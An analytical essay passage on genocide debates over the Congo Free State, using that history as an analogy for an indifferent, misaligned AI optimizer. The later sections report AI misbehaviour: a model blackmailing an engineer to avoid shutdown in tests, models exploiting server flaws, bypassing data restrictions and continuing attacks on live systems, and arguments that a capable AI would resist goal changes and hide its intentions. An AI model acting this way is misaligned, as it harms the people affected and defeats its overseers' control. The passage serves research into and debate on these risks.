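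Other arguments for genocide rest on numbers. The genocide scholar Adam Jones pointed to a shortage of men in later population figures as evidence of outright genocide. Such a shortage may show who died or left, but not whether anyone wanted to destroy their people. The total loss does not show intent either, and writers can accept similar losses while explaining them in opposite ways. In their introduction to *Koloniaal Congo*, Vanthemsche, Goddeeris and Lauro quote a text published in New York during the Second World War, in which Belgium's propaganda service said that the population had fallen from 30 million to 10 million, blamed slavery, wars and sleeping sickness, and credited Belgium with stopping the decline. They set it beside a recent blog that accuses Leopold of slaughtering 15 million people.

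In *A genocídium mérhetősége*, Zsiga (2025) tries to make the comparison more systematic by scoring four cases of colonial violence from 1 to 5 on total deaths, deaths per day, the share of the group that died, geographical extent, organisation, method and international reaction. She rates both the Congo and the German campaign against the Herero and Nama as "severe" and close to "critical", and thinks the German campaign best fits the legal definition of genocide.

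Zsiga also looks for a threshold by averaging low estimates of the share of the victim group that died in four recognised genocides: 57 per cent in the Holocaust, 21 in Cambodia, 20 at Srebrenica and 70 in Rwanda. The average is 42 per cent, so the Congo would qualify if the killing had taken half its people but not if it had taken a third. The verdict would depend largely on the estimate of the Congo's population in 1885, which has nothing to do with what the killers intended. The law sets no such percentage either. Zsiga's score for organisation comes closest to measuring intent because it rates how far a state planned the killing, but a state can organise forced labour just as carefully as extermination.

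Mark Levene, a historian of genocide, questions the requirement of intent. Roes cites his view that nobody intended to exterminate the victims in the colonial genocides of the period. On this view the Congo was typical in having no plan to exterminate, because colonial governments could destroy peoples while pursuing land, labour or order. Levene has a point about how such destruction usually happened, but he uses "genocide" in a wider sense than the Convention does. Under his definition the same killing can be both indifferent and genocidal, which the legal definition mostly rules out.

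*The Crime of the Congo* describes the killings both as genocidal and exterminationist and as the result of a deadly form of economic exploitation that tended towards atrocity. Using both descriptions is reasonable if it means that different killers had different aims, since some officers probably did want to wipe out peoples they thought incorrigible. It would be confusing as a description of a single policy.

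Georgi Verbeeck observed in *Legacies of an imperial past in a small nation* (2019) that the conventional definition has kept most historians from calling the atrocities genocide. He sees the debate as part of Belgium's move from denying its colonial past to examining it. He later wrote a chapter on the question, *Was there a Genocide in the Congo Free State?* (2024), for the English edition of the history to which De Roo contributed. The word matters so much to many people outside universities partly because, after Belgium's long silence, refusing to use it sounds like another denial.

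The Congolese Action Youth Platform, a campaign group, coined the term "Genocost". In *Commemorate Genocide against the People of DR Congo*, Garrison (2025) interviewed the group's Gaëtan-Dauphin Nzowo, who defined it as "genocide for economic gain" and said that foreigners had treated Congolese lives as disposable from Leopold's time to the present wars. Another activist, Musavuli, told the Morning Star that the Congolese had been calling for justice since 1885. *DR Congo Urges World to Recognise 'Genocost'* (Chemam, 2025) reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo now has a national day of remembrance for the Genocost. The campaigners hold it on 2 August, the anniversary of the 1998 invasion by Rwanda and Uganda.

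"Disposable" is close to what indifference means here, and the campaigners are right that a profit motive excuses no one. Their term is less useful for explaining a particular killing, because it covers 140 years of violence by different governments, companies and armies. It is now also used against Rwanda in that country's conflict with Congo. Critics say Congolese officials use it to compete with, or play down, the 1994 genocide of the Tutsi.

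### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

Criminal law does not generally treat killing without special intent as a lesser matter, though the argument over genocide can make it seem that way. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, separates four states of mind. The table applies them to the Congo.

| State of mind | What it means | Example from the Congo |
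|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A person wants the result, as an end or as a means | A sentry shoots a man to frighten his neighbours |
| Knowledge | He is practically certain that the result will follow | An agent keeps hostages without food after others have starved |
| Recklessness | He sees a serious, unjustified risk and ignores it | An official keeps men in the forest although nobody is clearing their fields |
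| Negligence | He misses a risk that a careful person would have seen | An official taxes a shrunken village by an old count |

Under the Code, killing is murder if it is done purposely, knowingly, or recklessly in a way that shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life". The law has therefore long been able to treat someone who kills without hatred as the same kind of criminal as someone who kills from hatred. Many courts also treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if he knew it. That rule is relevant to Leopold, who, in Emerson's words, chose not to interest himself.

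Some deaths belong in none of these rows. Steamers helped carry sleeping sickness up the river, but until scientists established in 1903 that tsetse flies spread it, an official could hardly have known how his transport system was spreading the disease. By contrast, anyone could see that people kept from their fields would run short of food.

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, murder or enslavement can be a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Unlike with genocide, the prosecutor does not have to show that anyone wanted to destroy a group. George Washington Williams, one of Leopold's earliest critics, used the phrase crimes against humanity in a letter to the US secretary of state about what he had seen in the Congo.

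The difference between intending a death and foreseeing it matters more in ethics. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas, sometimes permits a person to cause harm that he foresees, provided that the harm is not his means and the good he achieves is important enough to justify it. For example, a surgeon may cause pain to remove a tumour. The doctrine does not excuse the sentries who shot people to frighten others, because they used the deaths as a means. Leopold could say that he never intended the famine, but he would then have to show that the revenue justified it, and he spent much of the money on military expeditions and buildings.

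Many countries punish crimes more severely when hatred of a group motivated them, with good reason, because such crimes also threaten everyone else in the group. But it does not follow that the absence of hatred mitigates a killing, since the victim has the same right not to be killed either way. An indifferent killer may even have less excuse, because he has no passion to overcome and could often have prevented the deaths by giving up something he did not need.

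Passing orders through more hands also did not reduce responsibility. A sentry who risked being hunted himself if he refused had a partial excuse, and perhaps some of the young Europeans who were often feverish or drunk did too. Contending Modernities accuses Belgian Catholic missionaries of "an attitude of indifference" for ignoring the abuses, though some of them may have kept quiet to protect their missions. The men in Brussels had none of these excuses, because they were safe, had time to read the reports, and could have lowered the quotas with a letter.

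## The Congo as a model of an indifferent AI

The men in Brussels could have lowered the quotas, but the deaths did them little harm and they wanted the revenue. Some researchers worry that an advanced AI could one day be in much the same position, able to spare people's lives but with no reason to do so. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, argues in *The Problem* that such a system could wipe out humanity without malice. It compares people to the crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without a thought.

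Writers on AI risk have used the Congo Free State as a warning. Some describe it as a system that rewarded local agents for output and treated people mainly as tools or obstacles. They expect similar behavior from a misaligned AI, one whose effective goals differ from what people want of it. Others stress Leopold's character instead, because some other colonial rulers were less brutal.

### The argument in steps

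An optimizer is anything that selects actions by how much they raise some measured quantity, or score. A chess program is one example, and a company that judges everything by profit comes close. The argument that an indifferent optimizer will kill people runs as follows:

1. The optimizer takes whichever action gives it the highest score.
2. Human lives do not count in the score.
3. Some actions that kill people raise the score, and no harmless action raises it as much.
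4. Nothing else, such as lost labour or punishment, makes the deaths costly enough to outweigh the gain.
5. The optimizer therefore takes actions that kill people, although it has no wish to see anyone dead.

An Abir agent fits this description fairly well. His commission took no account of deaths. Taking hostages and flogging people brought in more rubber, at least for a while, and he lost almost nothing when a collector died.

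The condition that no harmless action works as well matters because an indifferent company has no taste for violence and would pay good wages if that were the cheapest way to get rubber. Buyers on the Gold Coast had to offer tappers something worth having. Abir could pay villagers almost nothing because it had no competitors and the state helped arm its posts. The guns and the monopoly made force profitable, and the company was indifferent enough to use it.

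### Choosing how hard to enforce a quota

A small example shows how much depends on the cost that an agent attaches to a death. Suppose he can choose how hard to enforce a quota. At level 0 he has no sentries and gets no rubber. Each further level brings in less extra rubber than the last, because the men run short of time and vines, but it kills more extra people, because they are already hungry and exhausted. Let *e* be the level of enforcement and *c* the cost of one death to the agent, in thousands of francs. Then suppose that:

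profit in thousands of francs = 20e − e²

deaths = e²

score = profit − c × deaths = 20e − e² − c × e²

The score is highest at e = 10 ÷ (1 + c), where a small increase in enforcement neither raises nor lowers it.

| Cost the agent counts per death (francs) | Level he chooses | Profit (francs) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 170 | 8.5 | 97,900 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 75,000 | 25 |
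| 4,000 | 2 | 36,000 | 4 |
| 9,000 | 1 | 19,000 | 1 |

The formulas are invented, but 170 and 1,000 francs are roughly what a collector earned Abir in one year and in six.

An agent who assigns no cost to deaths goes to level 10. The last step, from level 9, earns him only 1,000 francs and kills 19 people, or one person for every 53 francs. If he counted even one year of lost labour for each death, he would stop earlier, sparing 27 lives and reducing his profit by about 2 per cent.

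This pattern does not depend on the numbers chosen. Any smooth profit curve is almost flat near its top, so an agent who eases off a little there gives up hardly any profit. Deaths, however, are still rising steeply at that point. Officials who despised Africans may still have placed a small value on their lives, and in this example that small value saves about a quarter of the victims. An AI whose goal left out human lives would have no reason to ease off.

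If the agent places only a low value on each life, many people still die. At 1,000 francs a life, 25 people die, and he would have to give up four-fifths of his profit to reduce the deaths to one.

As the vines ran out, each collector was worth less to the company, and the example shows how this could make the killing worse even if nobody's feelings about the villagers changed. A company that expected to need its collectors for six more years would choose level 5, but one that expected to need them for a single year would choose level 8.5.

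Courts could deter agents from killing, but only if they punished killings often enough. If one killing in a hundred led to a conviction, the penalty would have to be as bad for the agent as losing 100,000 francs to deter him as much as a certain loss of 1,000 francs. The Congo had about twenty deputy prosecutors for the whole country, far too few for its courts to punish killings that often.

### A theorem about goals that leave things out

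*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a more general result about incomplete goals. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person builds a robot to improve the world but gives it a goal that includes only some of these features. The robot then keeps raising its score on that goal.

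If the robot settles on a final state of the world, every feature missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could give up a little of a missing feature and use the freed resources to get more of something its goal includes. That would raise its score, so it would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The table applies the same limit to two amounts, rubber and a village's welfare, meaning its food, rest and safety. The total is the sum of these two amounts.

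| Rubber | Village welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.5 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The total rises at first, because some rubber is worth a little lost rest, but then falls until people are collectively worse off than at the start. The last half unit of rubber reduces welfare by 3.1 units. Someone looking only at the first column would see steady progress.

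The theorem about missing features does not by itself show that the final state is terrible, since those features might not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore worked out when it must be. Suppose that, for every level of overall well-being, the possible states of the world that reach it lie within finite limits (mathematicians call such a set compact), so that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then any incomplete goal eventually takes the person below any chosen level, provided that a missing feature can fall far enough. If the states do not lie within such limits, at least one incomplete goal need not do so. The limits typically exist when each extra unit of something is worth less than the one before, or takes more resources to produce.

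The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The conference's summary of the reviews (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2020) was favourable but included a concern about how well the results apply to real settings. The Congo is a useful test of how well they apply because it fits some of the paper's assumptions and breaks others.

The model assumes that giving up any feature missing from the robot's objective makes room for more of what the robot maximizes. This assumption held for a villager's time, because he could collect rubber on days he did not spend clearing fields, but not for his life, because rubber collection needed living workers. A robot that depended on human labor would not reduce the number of people to zero, so the theorem does not predict extermination in the Congo. It fits an AI that can do without human workers better than it fits Leopold's state.

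Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot eventually gets the highest score it can. The Free State's agents were much less capable. They starved hostages whom they needed alive and wrecked the rubber vines, and their soldiers could account for a missing cartridge with a hand cut from anyone. The theorem describes what a competent optimizer does with a bad goal, so it cannot explain the deaths that came from waste and neglect.

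### Changing the goal in time

The person in the basic model sets the goal once and never changes it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two ways of doing better.

One safeguard is to make the robot leave everything outside its goal unchanged, so that any increase in its score is a real improvement. In the Congo, the limit of forty hours' work a month could have done something similar by protecting the rest of a man's time, but officials could get round it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of things. The forty-hour law was hard to apply even though it protected only time.

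The other way is for the person to check on the robot regularly and then change its goal or switch it off. In the worst case, the person should switch it off at once, because it might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain. The prospects are better if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The person can then keep improving things by giving it goals that cover whatever matters most at each stage. This also requires that the robot not interfere with attempts to change its goal.

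Reform in the Congo met none of these conditions. George Washington Williams's accusations had reached Brussels by 1891, but Belgium did not take over the territory until 1908. Meanwhile, the agents wasted both human lives and rubber vines, and Leopold's press bureau worked to discredit reformers.

### Whose goal it was

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot's owner is also its victim, because he cares about everything the robot destroys but failed to mention some of it. Leopold's position was different because he wanted revenue and got it.

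*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI to writing a contract, which can never cover everything the parties want. It calls an AI misaligned when its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. By this definition, the Free State was extremely misaligned if the relevant humans include the villagers, but fairly well aligned if only the king counts, though its agents may have used up the forest faster than he wanted.

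The case therefore illustrates why calling an AI "aligned" means little without saying with whom. It is weaker evidence about accidents, in which designers specify the wrong goal and regret it, because no one in charge of the Congo had wanted the villagers to flourish and left that goal out by mistake.

Abir's agents also had interests of their own, such as earning their commission. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats this as a basic difference between employees and machines. A human agent's interests may conflict with his employer's, whereas an AI has no inherent values and gets its objectives from its programmers. On this account, an AI's goals go wrong because nobody can specify them completely and correctly. An AI would then lack the private greed that drove much of the violence in the Congo.

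MIRI has a different view of where an AI's goals come from. Developers train a modern AI system until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals line by line. They don't know in detail what has formed inside it, and it may end up pursuing something that nobody chose. MIRI considers getting an AI to adopt a chosen goal at all (inner alignment) a more fundamental problem than choosing the right goal (outer alignment).

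The rubber quota looks much more like a failure of outer alignment than of inner alignment, since the men at the top asked for rubber and got it. If MIRI is right, the Congo illustrates the less important danger. It shows what can happen when people successfully give a powerful organisation a callous goal, but it is little help in understanding how a machine might acquire a goal of its own.

### The comparison with corporations

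A dispute about corporations raised many of the same issues. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had argued in BuzzFeed that the real danger to civilisation was runaway capitalism, not AI. He thought the billionaires who feared a machine that would do anything to achieve its goal were unconsciously describing their own companies.

Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agreed that corporations and future AIs might be alike in some ways. Both are non-human optimizers, even though corporations are made up of humans. He wrote that Facebook's employees know people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

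Alexander did not discuss colonies, but the sentry who held eleven wives hostage is an even starker example, because he used what he knew about their husbands. Learning what people value would therefore not be enough to make an AI safe. If its goal gave it no reason to respect those values, the knowledge would only help it coerce them.

Alexander rejected Chiang's conclusion. He pointed out that stars resemble fusion power plants, but this does not show that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant. Similarly, a resemblance between companies and AI does not show that AI is harmless. He also warned that people can find a plausible likeness between almost any two things.

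That warning applies just as much to people who use the Congo to argue that AI is dangerous. The history shows that an organisation can kill an enormous number of people without aiming to, but only evidence about AI can show whether future AI systems will have goals that leave out human lives and enough power to act on those goals. MIRI uses analogies to horses and crabgrass itself, but it lists relying too much on analogies among the common errors in thinking about AI.

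### Brakes that an AI might lack

Leopold's state had to keep many of its victims alive because it had no other way to collect rubber. MIRI expects that a sufficiently advanced AI would not need people for anything. Some optimists reply with the law of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is better at every task can gain by trading with someone who is worse. MIRI answers that the law does not protect the weaker party when the stronger one gains more by taking than by trading. After the car was invented, people stopped trading with horses and turned many of the surplus animals into glue.

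The Congo supports MIRI's answer. Abir needed the villagers but took the rubber by force because that was cheaper than trading for it. Being useful protected the villagers from extermination but also made them worth capturing. So even if humans stay useful to a powerful AI, their treatment would also depend on who sets the terms.

An AI that had no use for people would have no reason to enslave them. It might still want their land, energy or raw materials, and MIRI expects a conflict over such resources. In the enforcement example, this would make the cost of a death negative. If each death were worth 200 francs to the agent because it freed some land, he would choose level 12.5 instead of 10. The profit from rubber would fall to about 94,000 francs, but deaths would rise to 156. The agent would still feel no hatred, but he would no longer be indifferent to the deaths in practice, because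 each one would help him. He would be more like a settler who wanted land than a rubber company.

The Free State also depended on soldiers, who could mutiny, and on recognition by governments, which the reform campaign could turn against it. An AI that carried out its own plans might not need anyone's cooperation or recognition. Copies of one program would probably be less likely than conscripted soldiers to turn against their commander.

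MIRI also argues that an AI with a strong goal would treat any attempt to change that goal, or to switch the AI off, as an obstacle. Leopold resisted reform in much the same way, but he was 73 when he lost the Congo and died the following year. People could not count on outliving a bad AI, because programs do not age.

Some of the checks on present-day AI are much stronger than any in the Congo Free State. The few prosecutors there could observe very little, whereas a company that runs an AI system can in principle record every command the system issues. It can also stop the program without military force. MIRI thinks these advantages would disappear with an AI much more intelligent than people, because it could hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. The history of a colony run from Brussels by steamer and letter cannot be used to test that claim, which depends on how capable and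 deceptive such a system would be.

### Bad incentives or a bad ruler

Everyone who ran the Congo was human, so the case may be better evidence about human institutions than about machines. The similar abuses at Mpoko and in the Putumayo support an explanation based on incentives. If that is the main lesson, people should worry about what AI companies reward in their products and staff well before anyone builds a machine with alien goals.

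On the other reading, unequal power made exploitation possible in every colony, but how much people suffered also depended on the compassion or malevolence of those in charge. Critics reply that colonial powers generally kept exploiting people for as long as it was profitable, whatever their rulers were like.

The abuses under other governments rule out a strong version of the malevolent-ruler reading, but Leopold's choices still mattered in his own state. Calling him "malevolent" is misleading if it means that he enjoyed his victims' suffering. He seems to have been callous, and that was enough to lead to the abuses there.

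The reading matters because it points to a different danger, which is AI that is aligned with an owner like Leopold. Leopold had great difficulty finding people to do what he wanted. A ruler like him would have been far more dangerous with AI systems that did exactly as he told them, because they would not have fallen ill, joined a mutiny or talked to a missionary.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four kinds of failure in leading AI models that acted on their own in experiments, including coaching whistleblowers, sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Developers have good reason not to want a model that encourages accusations based on a few emails it may have misunderstood. But in the Congo, insiders who spoke out supplied some of the most important evidence. Complete obedience would make an AI safer under a decent owner but more dangerous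 under a callous one.

The people running the system also affected the death toll in ways an AI might not. A machine without contempt for Africans would have had no reason to flog children for laughing, and if it needed hostages, it would have fed them. On the other hand, some human agents showed restraint, like the one at Bongandanga who released a sick baby's mother when a missionary asked him to. Human indifference in the Congo was neither consistent nor complete, so it is an imperfect guide to a machine that gives human lives no weight.

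### Models that learn from human text

The argument from indifference depends on the assumption that human lives do not count in the optimizer's score. This is not obviously true of today's AI models, which learn from human writing full of concern for other people and are then trained by their developers to behave well. But human writing also contains plenty of contempt, such as that in Jules Jacques's letter about the people of Inongo, and a model could learn the contempt as well as the concern.

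In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An earlier Claude model had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model tends to fall back on what it absorbed from human text, including stories about dangerous AIs. In one experiment, they trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about AIs that behave well, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour in such tests to about zero.

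These results are evidence against the idea that an AI must be as indifferent as a quota. They also suggest that models behave better when their training examples include the reasons for good behaviour. Training a model on examples that merely avoided the bad action reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, while examples that included good ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 per cent. However, the tests covered a limited range of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues state that aligning superintelligent AI is still an unsolved problem.

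Models in use can still put a task ahead of its effects on other people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed data restrictions, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal impact. They are far less serious than forced labour, but the police tip shows how a model can complete a form without enough regard for the people who will read it.

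Anthropic considered some earlier incidents during cybersecurity tests more serious. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the company blamed them partly on its own security and partly on the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", which is close to what indifference means here.

IT Brief New Zealand reports that one of the models, Opus 4.7, recognised it had reached real systems and carried on. Another, Mythos 5, suspected it was on the open internet but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, which resembles Leopold's choice to take no interest in the abuses. A newer research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the system was real, whereas Abir's pay scheme gave its agents no such reason to stop.
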